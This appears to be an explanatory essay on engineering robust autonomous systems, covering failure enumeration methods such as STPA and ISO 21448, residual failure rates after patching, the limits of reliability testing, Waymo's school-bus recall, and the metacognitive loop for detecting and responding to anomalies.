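In *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems* (2008), Schmill, Oates and colleagues argue that "defensive design", in which engineers try to list the ways a system might fail and prepare for each one, is "often a losing battle". Their evidence is the first DARPA Grand Challenge, held in 2004. They argue that all fifteen entries were impressive feats of engineering, yet every vehicle met a situation for which it was unprepared.

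None of the fifteen vehicles finished the 142-mile course, and the best covered only 7.4 miles. But DARPA's official results suggest that many were not ready. Two withdrew before the start. One vehicle's brakes locked in the start area, two vehicles hit walls there, and another flipped at its first right-angle turn. Only eight of the 21 teams at the qualifying event had completed its 1.4-mile course, so at least seven of the fifteen finalists had not. Farther along the route, an embankment, a ridge of earth and some loose wire each stopped a vehicle. A team preparing for a desert race could have listed all of these hazards. The failures seem to have come more from incomplete lists of hazards and too little testing than from events nobody could have foreseen.

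The next race supports this reading. In October 2005, 23 vehicles attempted a 132-mile desert course and five completed it, four of them within the ten-hour limit (DARPA, 2006). All but one of the 23 went farther than the best vehicle of 2004. One finisher, Team TerraMax, had reached only mile 1.2 in the first race. DARPA (2014) later mentioned the analysis of "lessons learned" from that race. If desert failures had been impossible to anticipate, 19 months of work should not have made so much difference.

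The vehicles that finished did not necessarily have complete lists of possible failures, however. DARPA described the race as largely a test of software that could adapt and "learn", through repeated exposure, how passable and impassable ground appeared to the sensors. Such software doesn't need a separate rule for every rock and ditch. Eighteen of the 23 vehicles still failed to finish, even though the organisers had made the environment much less open than an ordinary road. Thrun's *Stanley*, an account of the winning vehicle, explains that a file of 2,935 points defined the approximate route, with corridor widths and speed limits, so the vehicles needed no global path planning. DARPA acknowledged that a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments was still some way off.

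The 2004 race is therefore poor evidence that failures cannot all be listed. Schmill and colleagues have a better argument when they ask how a designer could plan for every possible disturbance, because more preparation time wouldn't remove that difficulty.

### Listing effects instead of causes

The best reply to the claim that failures cannot all be listed is that engineers can list harmful effects, or the commands that could produce them, instead of causes. A collision may have endlessly many possible causes, but "the robot hits a pedestrian" is a single entry, so engineers may be able to finish such a list.

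In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method that Leveson and Thomas teach, analysts first choose the losses they want to prevent, such as injury or a stolen parcel. They then identify hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. One hazard for the delivery robot is that it comes too close to a person. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, none of which should mention a component or a cause. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, in this case that the robot must keep a minimum distance from people.

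Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back. In the robot, a navigation computer commands the brakes and receives wheel speeds and range readings, while a remote operator supervises the computer. The analysts then take each command and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command to brake, they might write:

- The computer does not give the command when a pedestrian steps in front of the robot.
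- The computer gives the command on a crossing as a car approaches.
- The computer gives the command too late to stop before the pedestrian.
- The computer ends the command too soon, before the robot has stopped on a slope.

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". The claim is plausible because the categories depend on logic rather than on what engineers learn about pavements. A command is either given or not, and a given command can be wrong for the situation, badly timed or of the wrong duration.

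But complete categories don't produce a complete list of unsafe commands. Each entry also needs a context, such as "when a pedestrian steps in front", and contexts are as open-ended as McCarthy's conditions. An analyst who has never thought about a dog's lead stretched across the pavement won't write an entry for it. A broader entry, "the computer does not brake when an obstacle is ahead", would cover the lead, but someone would still have to make the robot recognise a thin, sagging cord as an obstacle.

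Analysts return to causes in the last step of STPA, when they work out why an unsafe command might occur or why the machine might fail to carry out a safe one. The cause could be wrong feedback, a design error or a broken component. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, sorts the scenarios into four classes, according to where the control loop becomes unsafe, and looks for solutions to each class. Each of the four classes can contain any number of detailed scenarios.

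Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causal scenarios that traditional methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They advocate the method, however, and finding more scenarios than traditional methods doesn't mean finding all of them. Still, even the critics of built-in responses expect that a short list of failure types and remedies is possible. Perlis suspects that a fairly small core of anomaly types and remedies would suit virtually every domain. Schmill and colleagues hypothesize that disturbances can cause failure in only a limited number of distinct ways, and that there are generally even fewer ways of coping. Their research is meant to test this.

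### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 is a practical compromise for an industry that can list its hazards but not everything that might trigger them. It covers harm that a driving system can cause without malfunctioning, for example when glare exceeds the limits of a working camera. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. Glare still counts as a fault in the broad sense used here.

Becker and colleagues explain how the 2019 version divides driving scenarios into four areas:

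| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the designers | Area 1: the system can handle the scenario | Area 2: the designers know that the system cannot handle it |
| Unknown to the designers | Area 4: the system would handle it anyway | Area 3: the system would fail, and nobody knows yet |

For a scenario in Area 2, manufacturers change the system or restrict its use until they can show that the danger is under control, which moves the scenario to Area 1. They look for Area 3 scenarios through analysis, road and track tests, and simulation, and each one they find moves to Area 2. If a road test happens to reveal a new kind of scenario, engineers can simulate many variations of it. Manufacturers don't search for Area 4 scenarios, which the system can already handle safely.

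The specialists whom Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that manufacturers are unlikely ever to empty Area 3. Compliance doesn't require them to. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the standard's safety case is founded on proof that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe ones. Manufacturers therefore don't need a complete list, but they have to judge how much danger lies outside the one they have.

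### From an effect to a response

Becker and colleagues also applied the standard's process, using STPA among other tools, to a generic car that drives itself on highways but needs a driver ready to take over. They identified four hazards: leaving the lane or road, moving into an occupied space, stopping partway through a lane change, and interfering with a more important safety system. They found 59 potential triggering events linked to sensors, algorithms and other system limits, and 22 linked to foreseeable misuse. Although they had started with only four hazards, they proposed 126 example measures to deal with these events.

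In one of their examples, a car with no lane markings to guide it may follow the vehicle in front, which is dangerous if that vehicle is swerving. The suggested remedy is to check the leading vehicle's path against surrounding landmarks, which helps only with that problem. In the other example, a camera can't detect crosswinds or black ice, so the car should compare its planned path with the path it actually takes. This comparison requires no knowledge of wind or ice, and it might also reveal a soft tyre. But the right correction depends on what caused the drift, because steering harder may counter a crosswind but start a skid on ice.

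With a finite list of effects, engineers therefore know what to detect and which constraints to design and test against, whatever the cause, but they don't have a response that works for every cause. Leveson and Thomas deliberately keep solutions out of their constraints so that designers don't settle on one too early. One of their aviation examples requires that if aircraft come too close together, the violation "must be detected and measures taken to prevent collision". Designers still have to find those measures, which may differ from one cause to another.

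Detection can fail too. Even without knowing about noise from the legs, the Mars lander's designers could have required the engines to keep running until touchdown. But a monitor using the same leg sensors would still have registered the false landing. To detect a harmful effect, a machine needs at least one source of information that the fault hasn't corrupted.

The cause of a failure can remain unknown for years even when its effect is obvious. In the 2005 race, Carnegie Mellon's Highlander was doing very well until its engine began to lose power, and DARPA records that Stanley passed it near the 100-mile mark. Robohub's *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures* (2017) reports that the likely cause, a small fuel-injector controller, was identified only recently. An earlier rollover may have damaged the controller, and pressing on it could make the engine lose power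 or fail. To save Highlander's lead, a response would have had to work without that diagnosis.

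## How much risk remains after known failures are fixed

An incomplete list of failures does little harm if the missing ones almost never happen. Engineers therefore need some idea of the residual failure rate, which is how often a machine will still fail after they fix every failure mode seen so far. They can't observe this rate directly, because the failures haven't happened yet, but they can work out what it depends on.

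### What repair leaves behind

Suppose a machine has many separate faults, each of which causes failures at random at its own steady rate, and engineers fix each fault perfectly as soon as it causes its first failure. If fault *i* would cause *r*ᵢ failures an hour, the chance that it is still hidden after *t* hours is exp(−*r*ᵢ *t*). A hidden fault contributes its full rate and a fixed one contributes nothing, so the expected residual failure rate is:

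*R*(*t*) = Σ *r*ᵢ exp(−*r*ᵢ *t*)

Consider a machine with ten common faults and 10,000 rare ones. Each group starts out causing 0.1 failures an hour.

| | Ten common faults | 10,000 rare faults |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per hour from each fault | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Failures per hour from the group at the start | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a given fault is still hidden after 1,000 hours | about 1 in 22,000 | about 99 in 100 |
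| Faults fixed by then | almost certainly all ten | about 100 |
| Failures per hour from the group after 1,000 hours | 0.000005 | 0.099 |

After 1,000 hours, the engineers' log would look excellent, with about 110 failures and a working fix for each, but the total rate has fallen only from 0.2 failures an hour to about 0.099. Ten repairs to common faults account for nearly all of that drop, while the 100 or so repairs to rare faults lowered the rate by only 0.001. Halving the rate again would take another 69,000 hours, or nearly eight years of continuous running, and about 5,000 more repairs.

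A fleet accumulates the hours faster than a single machine, because *t* is the total running time of all the machines and engineers can apply one repair to all of them. But each fault still has to cause a failure before anyone fixes it, so the fleet would eventually have about 10,000 failures, however quickly the engineers worked.

### Estimating the unseen share

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a kind not yet seen. It doesn't require the rate of each kind of failure, which nobody knows for a real machine. In a record where failures can recur, the estimate is the number of kinds that appear exactly once divided by the total number of failures.

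To check the estimate on the same machine, suppose the engineers repair nothing for 1,000 hours. Each group of faults should cause about 100 failures, or 200 in total. The common faults appear about ten times each, so almost none appears exactly once, but about 99 of the rare ones do. The estimate is 99/200, or about one half. The formula gives the same answer, since the unseen faults account for 0.099 of the 0.2 failures an hour. The two agree because the expected number of faults seen exactly once is Σ *r*ᵢ *t* exp(−*r*ᵢ *t*), which is the residual failure rate multiplied by *t*.

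The estimate depends on seeing the same kinds of failure repeat. If engineers fix every fault after its first failure, each kind appears only once and the ratio is 1 for any machine. To see repeats, they would have to keep an unrepaired copy running in simulation. Otherwise, they would have to fall back on counting how many new kinds of failure appeared recently. They also have to decide which failures are the same kind, which can be hard when different faults produce the same effect.

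The *Handbook of Software Reliability and Security Testing Part 2* (2013), from the US defence information centre CSIAC, describes a related measure called the "reliability maturity metric". It takes the failure modes that engineers intend to fix and measures what fraction of their combined expected initial failure rate comes from modes that testing has already revealed. For the machine in the example, that fraction would be about one half after 1,000 hours.

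### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

Fault rates in real software vary at least as widely as those in the example. The best-known evidence comes from a 1984 study by Edward Adams of IBM, who modelled how often individual defects in the company's software caused problems for users. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites his finding that about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of execution. A tester who ran 100 computers continuously for a year would have only a 2 percent chance of meeting any given one of these faults. But if a program contained 5,000 of them, each user who ran it continuously would meet one a year on average.

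Adams also found that most of the benefit of preventive fixes came from removing a relatively small number of high-rate defects, which came to light early in the software's life. This finding favours patching. Although there were many rare faults, the common ones caused a disproportionate share of the problems, so the study is stronger evidence that software contains very many faults than that those faults cause frequent failures.

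Other records show a similar pattern of large early gains and slow later ones. Nagel and Skrivan ran programs repeatedly on independently generated inputs to measure the rate of each error, and their report, *Software reliability*, stresses how widely those rates varied. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reproduces the results for one program, which failed on 98 percent of inputs after one bug was removed. Two more repairs cut the failure rate to 0.26 percent, but the next three reduced it only to 0.077 percent.

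In a test of a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, a statistical model put the average time to the next failure at 289 units after 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, the estimate was 1,054 units. Total running time had increased nearly 12 times, but the estimated time to the next failure had increased less than four times. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and removing them improves reliability less.

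*Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* argues that developers typically find only a small fraction of software errors before release, and that the remaining errors, though each is unlikely to cause trouble, can together produce a significant rate of failure.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Engineers can run a repaired machine for a long time, but whether this proves that the residual failure rate is negligible depends on how low the rate has to be. Civil aviation sets a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The target excludes software faults, an exemption that Littlewood and Strigini consider unreasonable.

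The best result a tester can get is a long run with no failures. For a tester with no prior opinion about the software, the chance that it will run another *t* hours without failing, after *t*₀ hours without failure, is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for 1,000 more. An even chance of running for another billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years. A tester who already trusted the software could stop sooner, but most of the final confidence would then come from that prior trust, which would also need evidence to support it.

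Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion by calculating how long testers would wait for a failure. If a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

They also calculated how long it would take to reach the required reliability by fixing bugs one at a time. In Nagel and Skrivan's program, each repair cut the failure rate by about three-quarters on average. If that trend continued, and the program handled ten inputs a second, engineers would need only 23 repairs to meet the flight target, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. For a slower system that received one input a minute and could fail less than once in a billion hours, the last bug they needed to remove would take 42 years to appear, even if testers ran the system at 1,000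 times its normal speed.

Computers have since made simulated testing much faster and cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this has moved the limits on what testing can show, but point out that it makes other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment and the method for judging each result can be trusted. The limits depend on the system and on the evidence that engineers can collect about it, and they reject the common reading that their first paper set a fixed number. Similarly, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

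The remaining risk is harder to estimate in an open environment. Tests can predict the failure rate in use only if their inputs resemble, in kind and frequency, those the machine will meet, and a simulator includes only the hazards that someone has modelled.

A designer who relies on a general robustness mechanism can't assume a tiny failure rate either. One such mechanism runs several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and compares their outputs. If two versions each failed independently on one input in 10,000, both would fail on only one input in 100 million. In the experiments Littlewood and Strigini cite, separate versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. Teams make similar mistakes, and an input that makes one version fail is often difficult for the others.

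A system can be extremely reliable even if no one could prove it beforehand. American telephone switches reportedly kept downtime within a limit of three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence for their reliability came from operating many copies over a long period, and a newly repaired machine has no such record.

### Repairs that add faults

The formula for the residual failure rate, like most statistical models of software debugging, assumes perfect repairs, but a repair can fail or introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nothing limits how much damage a bad fix can do, and that engineers seem able to rule out a new fault only by running the software for a long time without seeing one.

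The risk that a fix will introduce a new fault matters most when the original fault is rare, because fixing it prevents so few failures. Suppose a user plans to run a program continuously for ten more years, and it contains one of Adams's once-in-5,000-years faults. The fault should cause an average of 0.002 failures in that time. If the fix has more than a one-in-500 chance of introducing a fault that causes one equally harmful failure, the user is better off without it. Adams similarly concluded from the IBM data that, once software had seen some hundreds of months of use, the typical user would do better to fix most defects only after they caused trouble than to install every available fix in advance.

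For a developer with 10,000 installations, the same fault should cause about 20 failures in ten years, which may well justify a repair. But a bad fix would also reach every installation and could cause many failures before anyone withdrew it.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

A recent software recall shows how hard it can be to tell whether a repair has worked. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, runs driverless taxis in several American cities, where drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus that was letting children off, then drove around it. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on October 17. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's system was driving about two million miles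 a week and judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a software update. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this problem until a release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that release, the feature could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and make it drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

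The repair stopped the cars from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying still for the bus. Waymo also made other changes to how the cars behaved around school buses. On October 30, it decided to send out the repair without waiting for the next scheduled release. All 3,067 affected vehicles received it between November 5 and 17, before Waymo filed the recall on December 10. The company attributed 12 traffic citations to the defect, the last on November 14, and reported no collisions. Waymo believed that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

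Waymo cars continued to pass school buses illegally in Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on its buses. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated November 20, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after November 5, when Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. Some may have involved cars still waiting for the repair, but this can't explain the later violations. In early December, Waymo spent four hours testing two cars around seven of the district's buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that two or three more violations followed, and that the total had reached 24 by mid-January.

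At least one of these incidents had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus on January 12 and asked a remote human assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause, but changing how the car weighed the risk of blocking a bus would not prevent a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer. The district's transport director also told School Transportation News that some Waymo cars had not stopped at all, whereas the recall report described cars that were stopping or had stopped before they moved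 off.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. NHTSA will also investigate their causes. It has not found that the repair failed, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential in the agency's filing. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) also reports this claim.

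Neither statement gives a failure rate. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished the repair, so most of the incidents could have occurred over the following year even at a much lower rate. Waymo's months without a citation include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The Austin figures are somewhat more useful. The district counted about 1.5 violations a week up to November 20, then five more in the next eight weeks, or about 0.6 a week. Leaving out the Christmas holiday makes the difference smaller. This suggests that the repair helped but did not fully fix the problem, although the numbers are small and Waymo's mileage in the city may have changed.

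Waymo may have fully repaired the defect it described while its cars kept passing stopped school buses for other reasons, or the repair may have been incomplete. The public record fits either explanation. If the first is right, the formula should count several faults behind the single effect "passes a stopped school bus", and Waymo had removed only one of them.

Waymo has recalled its software for other failure modes. NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025) covers a recall from May 2025. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged two more recalls, the first because cars might slow down but then drive into standing water on faster roads, and the second because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways. Both problems were discovered after the fleet had passed 100 million miles. In each case, Waymo had no finished remedy when it reported the problem, so it restricted where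 or when the cars could drive. Such a restriction requires much less knowledge of the fault than a repair does, but it reduces service. These recalls show that new kinds of failure were still appearing, but not how many remain.

### When patching is enough

A supporter of failure-specific algorithms can accept the formula and still argue that the remaining risk is small, because a machine may have few faults. The term *r* exp(−*r* *t*) is largest when *r* equals 1/*t*, because engineers have probably already fixed a more frequent fault and a rarer one contributes little. Its maximum is about 0.37/*t*. A machine that started with 20 faults therefore has an expected residual rate of at most 0.0074 failures an hour after 1,000 hours, whatever the individual rates. After 100,000 hours, the limit is one failure in about 13,600 hours. This may be good enough for a simple robot in a controlled warehouse,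 if its engineers know how many faults it started with and nothing important changes.

Some evidence from industry suggests a short tail. Tandem Computers (1996), a maker of fault-tolerant computers, compared nine models of how software reliability improves during testing. The simplest, an exponential model that treats all remaining defects as equally easy to find, gave the most stable and accurate predictions, which makes it useful for deciding how long to test. But faults as rare as those in Adams's study would hardly affect the number of defects found in weeks or months of testing, so the model's success doesn't rule them out.

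Patching can also be enough when there are many rare failures but they do little harm. Suppose a general mechanism would prevent £100 of damage each time an unseen fault caused a failure. At the 0.099 failures an hour in the earlier example, it would save £9.90 an hour. If it also caused one needless stop every ten hours, at £50 a time, it would cost £5 an hour and be worth having. If each failure did only £20 of damage, the mechanism would save £1.98 an hour, less than it cost, and would not be worth including. A driverless car that stops when unsure involves a similar trade-off, but a single unseen failure that kills someone could outweigh a great many needless stops.

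To show that patching is enough, a company would need a record of every failure, including repeats, with its cause and the harm it did. The harm done when a failure first appears matters most, because a later patch can't prevent it. The company would also need to count the failures its repairs introduced. For a particular repair, it should compare failures with opportunities to fail. For Waymo, that means counting both the stopped school buses its cars met and the ones they passed, before and after November 2025.

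A long period with no new kinds of failure would be good evidence too. If none appears in *T* hours or miles, the residual rate is below about 3/*T* at the 95 percent confidence level. At two million miles a week, a full year without a new kind of failure would put the rate below about one in 35 million miles. This bound holds only while the software and its surroundings stay much the same. The August 2025 update came after 100 million miles of driving and introduced a new kind of failure that those miles could not have revealed.

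## Monitoring expectations and choosing a generic repair

The first machine to encounter a new kind of failure has no patch for it, so it needs a way of coping that doesn't depend on knowing the cause. Anderson, Perlis and colleagues developed a detailed proposal for one, the metacognitive loop, in a series of papers from 2005 onwards. Metacognition is reasoning about one's own reasoning. The loop is a software module that monitors another program, called the host, and intervenes when the host's results differ from what they should be.

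### Note, assess and guide

The host's designers give the module a set of expectations, access to sensor readings and a list of corrective actions. Cox, Oates and Perlis (2011), in *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture*, give the example of the action "go to location X", which might carry the expectation "be at location X within ten seconds". The module then works as follows:

1. Note: it compares each expectation with the readings and records an anomaly when they disagree.
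2. Assess: it estimates how serious and urgent the anomaly is and what probably caused it.
3. Guide: it selects a response that the host can carry out and has the host do so.
4. Repeat: it keeps monitoring, and if the anomaly persists, it tries another response or gives up.

*The Metacognitive Loop*, by Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, gives a short list of general responses, including trying again, confirming the data, checking the equipment, making small random changes, starting a training routine, ignoring the problem, abandoning the task, shutting down and asking for help.

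The dialogue program that takes typed orders for trains uses several of these. If the user doesn't answer a question within the expected time, the program repeats it. If the silence continues, it asks whether everything is OK, and eventually it may stop expecting an answer. The program also handles corrections better than the original version did. Suppose there are two trains in Boston, a user types "Send the Boston train to New York", the program sends the wrong one, and the user replies "No, send the Boston train to New York". The original program sent the same train again. With the loop added, the program detects the contradiction and chooses the other train. If there were no other train in Boston, it would ask for the train's name.

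### One missing reward

Early versions of the module went straight from an anomaly to a response. Schmill and colleagues added a stage in between because one anomaly can have several possible causes, and some causes become apparent only when several anomalies occur together. Their module organises its knowledge into three ontologies, which are networks of linked concepts ranging from the abstract to the specific. The first contains indications that something is wrong, the second types of failure, and the third responses.

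Together, the ontologies form a Bayesian network. Each node is a statement with a probability of being true, and the links determine how evidence for one statement changes the probability of others. Cox and Perlis explain in *Self-adjusting autonomous systems* that an indication is true if the module has observed it. A failure is true if it has happened, which the module can only infer. A response is true if it would probably repair the failure.

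Schmill and colleagues trace an example through the network. A learning program on a grid is about to enter a square where it has always found a reward. Someone has moved the reward, but the program still expects to receive it. It also expects one sensor reading to fall by one and another to stay the same.

- Indications: The two sensor readings change as expected, but no reward arrives. The module raises the probability of the general nodes "reward" and "unchanged", and these raise the probability of the event "reward not received".
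- Failures: That event has links to "sensor failure" and "model error". Both become more probable, and so do more specific failures beneath them, such as a sensor that reports nothing or a predictive model that no longer fits the world.
- Responses: A faulty predictive model points to "modify predictive models". For this program, that could mean exploring more, learning faster, or erasing what it has learned and starting again.

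The module ranks the possible responses by expected cost. If a response costs *c* to try and has probability *p* of working, its expected cost is *c* × (1 − *p*), and the module tries the response with the lowest value first. With illustrative numbers:

| Response | Cost | Chance of working | Expected cost | Expected cost after more exploration fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore more | 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | ruled out |
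| Test the reward sensor | 3 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 (chance now 0.3) |
| Erase and relearn | 10 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 (chance now 0.8) |

The module first tries exploring more. If that doesn't help, it lowers the probability that exploring more will work, adds any new indications and updates the whole network. In this example, the update also reverses the order of the other two responses.

The formula measures the expected cost wasted on a failed attempt, so it doesn't always produce the sequence with the lowest average cost. Suppose one repair costs 10 and works 90 percent of the time, while another costs 2 and works 40 percent of the time, independently of the first. The formula gives them expected costs of 1.0 and 1.2, so the module starts with the first repair, and the average total cost is 10.2. Starting with the second would reduce that average to 8.

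Deciding when a repair has failed is harder. Schmill and colleagues point out that a repair may take time, need feedback from the host or work only some of the time, and they left the question to further research.

### Many disturbances, few kinds of failure

The loop can be general only if its categories are general, so its central hypothesis is that failures take few forms and need even fewer kinds of response. Schmill and colleagues call a module domain-general if engineers can attach it to many different hosts with little extra work, and anomaly-general if virtually every anomaly fits one of its categories.

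*Clashes in the Infosphere, General Intelligence, and Metacognition* (Perlis and Cox, 2012) reports attaching a prototype to search-and-rescue robots, real and simulated Mars-style rovers, a simulated air traffic control system and a language interface. This is some evidence that the module works across domains, although the paper gives no performance figures. It is much less informative about whether the module can handle all kinds of anomalies. To test that, researchers could take several years of incident reports from a fleet whose incidents were not used to design the categories, then count how many incidents the categories covered and how many the listed responses would have repaired.

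### The 2006 grid experiment

Anderson and colleagues ran the most detailed test of monitoring in this line of work. Their host program used Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning that keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each situation. After taking action *a* in situation *s*, the program updates the value:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

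Here *r* is the reward received, *s*′ is the new situation and max *Q*(*s*′, *b*) is the value of the best action available there. The learning rate *α*, set at 0.5, controls how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount *γ*, set at 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. The program chose the highest-valued action 95 percent of the time and a random one the other 5 percent, to keep exploring.

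The program moved around an 8 by 8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. Each time it collected one, it restarted from a random square. After 10,000 steps, the researchers abruptly changed both rewards and let the program take 10,000 more. They tested 22 such changes, with 20 runs of each, and measured performance as the average reward per step divided by the best possible average.

They also scored the size of each change:

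*D* = *T*/16 + 3*V*⁺ + *V*⁻

*T* is the number of squares from which the best direction changed, *V*⁺ is the number of penalties that became rewards, and *V*⁻ is the number of rewards that became penalties. Swapping rewards of 19 and 21 scored 0. Swapping a reward of 10 with a penalty of 10 scored 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, because the program had to reverse direction on all 64 squares. A penalty that becomes a reward counts triple because a program that has learned to avoid a corner rarely revisits it.

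Standard Q-learning adapts to changes by itself, but the larger the change, the worse it performed afterwards (a correlation of −0.85). The researchers compared it with five versions that had a monitor:

| Version | What triggered a response | Response | Mean performance after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No monitor | None | 0.530 |
| Simple | Expected reward missing three times in a row | Erase and relearn | 0.545 |
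| Sensitive | Three anomalies, including long waits and low average reward | Erase and relearn | 0.546 |
| Steady exploration | As for sensitive | 80% random moves for 2,000 steps | 0.510 |
| Decaying exploration | As for sensitive | 80% random moves, falling to 5% over 2,000 steps | 0.526 |
| Sophisticated | Three anomalies, each scored for seriousness | Erase and relearn if the total exceeds 7, otherwise explore more for a while | 0.567 |

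The best version improved on standard Q-learning by about 7 percent. The simple version's advantage grew with the size of the change (a correlation of 0.79), but it did worse than standard Q-learning after small changes because it discarded a policy that was still nearly right. The sensitive version sometimes discarded three or four policies in one run. To avoid this, the sophisticated version waited at least 2,000 steps after each response before responding again.

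The ranking also depends on how long the researchers measured. Steady exploration had the lowest average over all 10,000 steps after the change, but over the last 2,000 it scored 0.70, compared with 0.60 for standard Q-learning. Steady exploration might have ranked higher in a longer experiment.

Large changes exposed a weakness in the monitoring. Suppose a move that used to earn 10 now earns −10. If we ignore later rewards, the move's estimated value falls from 10 to 0 after one visit and to −5 after a second, and then the program avoids it. If the monitor responds only after three surprises, the third may not come for a long time. For similar reasons, the sophisticated version sometimes had too little information to recognise how serious a change was, so it explored more when it should have started again, and did worse than the sensitive version.

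The published accounts differ on how consistent the improvement was. Anderson and colleagues wrote that the sophisticated version matched or beat standard Q-learning in all cases, but Haidarian and colleagues, summarising the same experiment, wrote that it sometimes underperformed after mid-range changes. The researchers designed the later versions to correct weaknesses they had seen on the same 22 changes, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones. The experiment didn't test the three ontologies, because its monitors used hand-written triggers and a decision tree.

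No experiment by this group compares the loop with a fix written for the same change. Such a fix would be easy to write for the grid. All 22 changes altered both rewards, so after the first unexpected reward the program could go directly to the other corner, at most 13 moves away. With both new values recorded, it could then head for the better reward from each square. This should bring performance close to the best possible within a few dozen steps, far above 0.567. But the fix would not search the middle of the grid for a new reward, whereas a program that erased its policy and explored again might find one there.

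Schmill and colleagues concede that designers could easily have anticipated and hardcoded all of the monitoring in this example. Q-learning could also already adapt without help. Many machines, however, follow fixed policies because random exploration would be dangerous, and a faulty one stays faulty until something intervenes. Monitoring could help those machines more, provided they have a safe response.

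### A tank that discovered it could shoot

Haidarian and colleagues describe a case in which the loop found a solution its designers had not supplied. The case comes from Bolo, a computer game in which tanks capture armed bunkers called pillboxes. The tank's planning program had no plan for a hostile pillbox, so the first one the tank met destroyed it. This violated the module's main expectation, that the tank would survive.

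The module compared earlier successes and failures and found that only pillboxes with intact armour had destroyed the tank. It then looked for an action that would reduce a pillbox's armour, but the program had no record of one. So it ranked all the tank's actions by how likely they were to have that effect and tested them in turn until it found that firing at the pillbox worked.

A rule to shoot hostile pillboxes would have saved the first tank, but the loop had to lose that tank before it could learn the rule. This is acceptable only because the game supplies another tank. The right action also had to be on the list already, although nobody had recorded its effect on pillboxes. Still, the example goes further than the grid experiment because the module added knowledge that would help with later pillboxes. It is a single demonstration, though, and Haidarian and colleagues don't report how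 often the method succeeds.

### When monitoring pays

Anderson and colleagues also give a test for whether monitoring is worthwhile. Over some period, let *D* be the number of true detections and *V* the average value of responding to one. Let *F* be the number of false alarms and *I* the average cost of responding to one. Monitoring improves performance when:

*D* × *V* > *F* × *I*

Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 trips a month, and something unexpected interferes with 20 of them. The monitor detects 15 of these cases, and responding saves £40 each time, or £600 in total. The monitor also raises 50 false alarms that cost £5 each, or £250 in total, so it is worth having.

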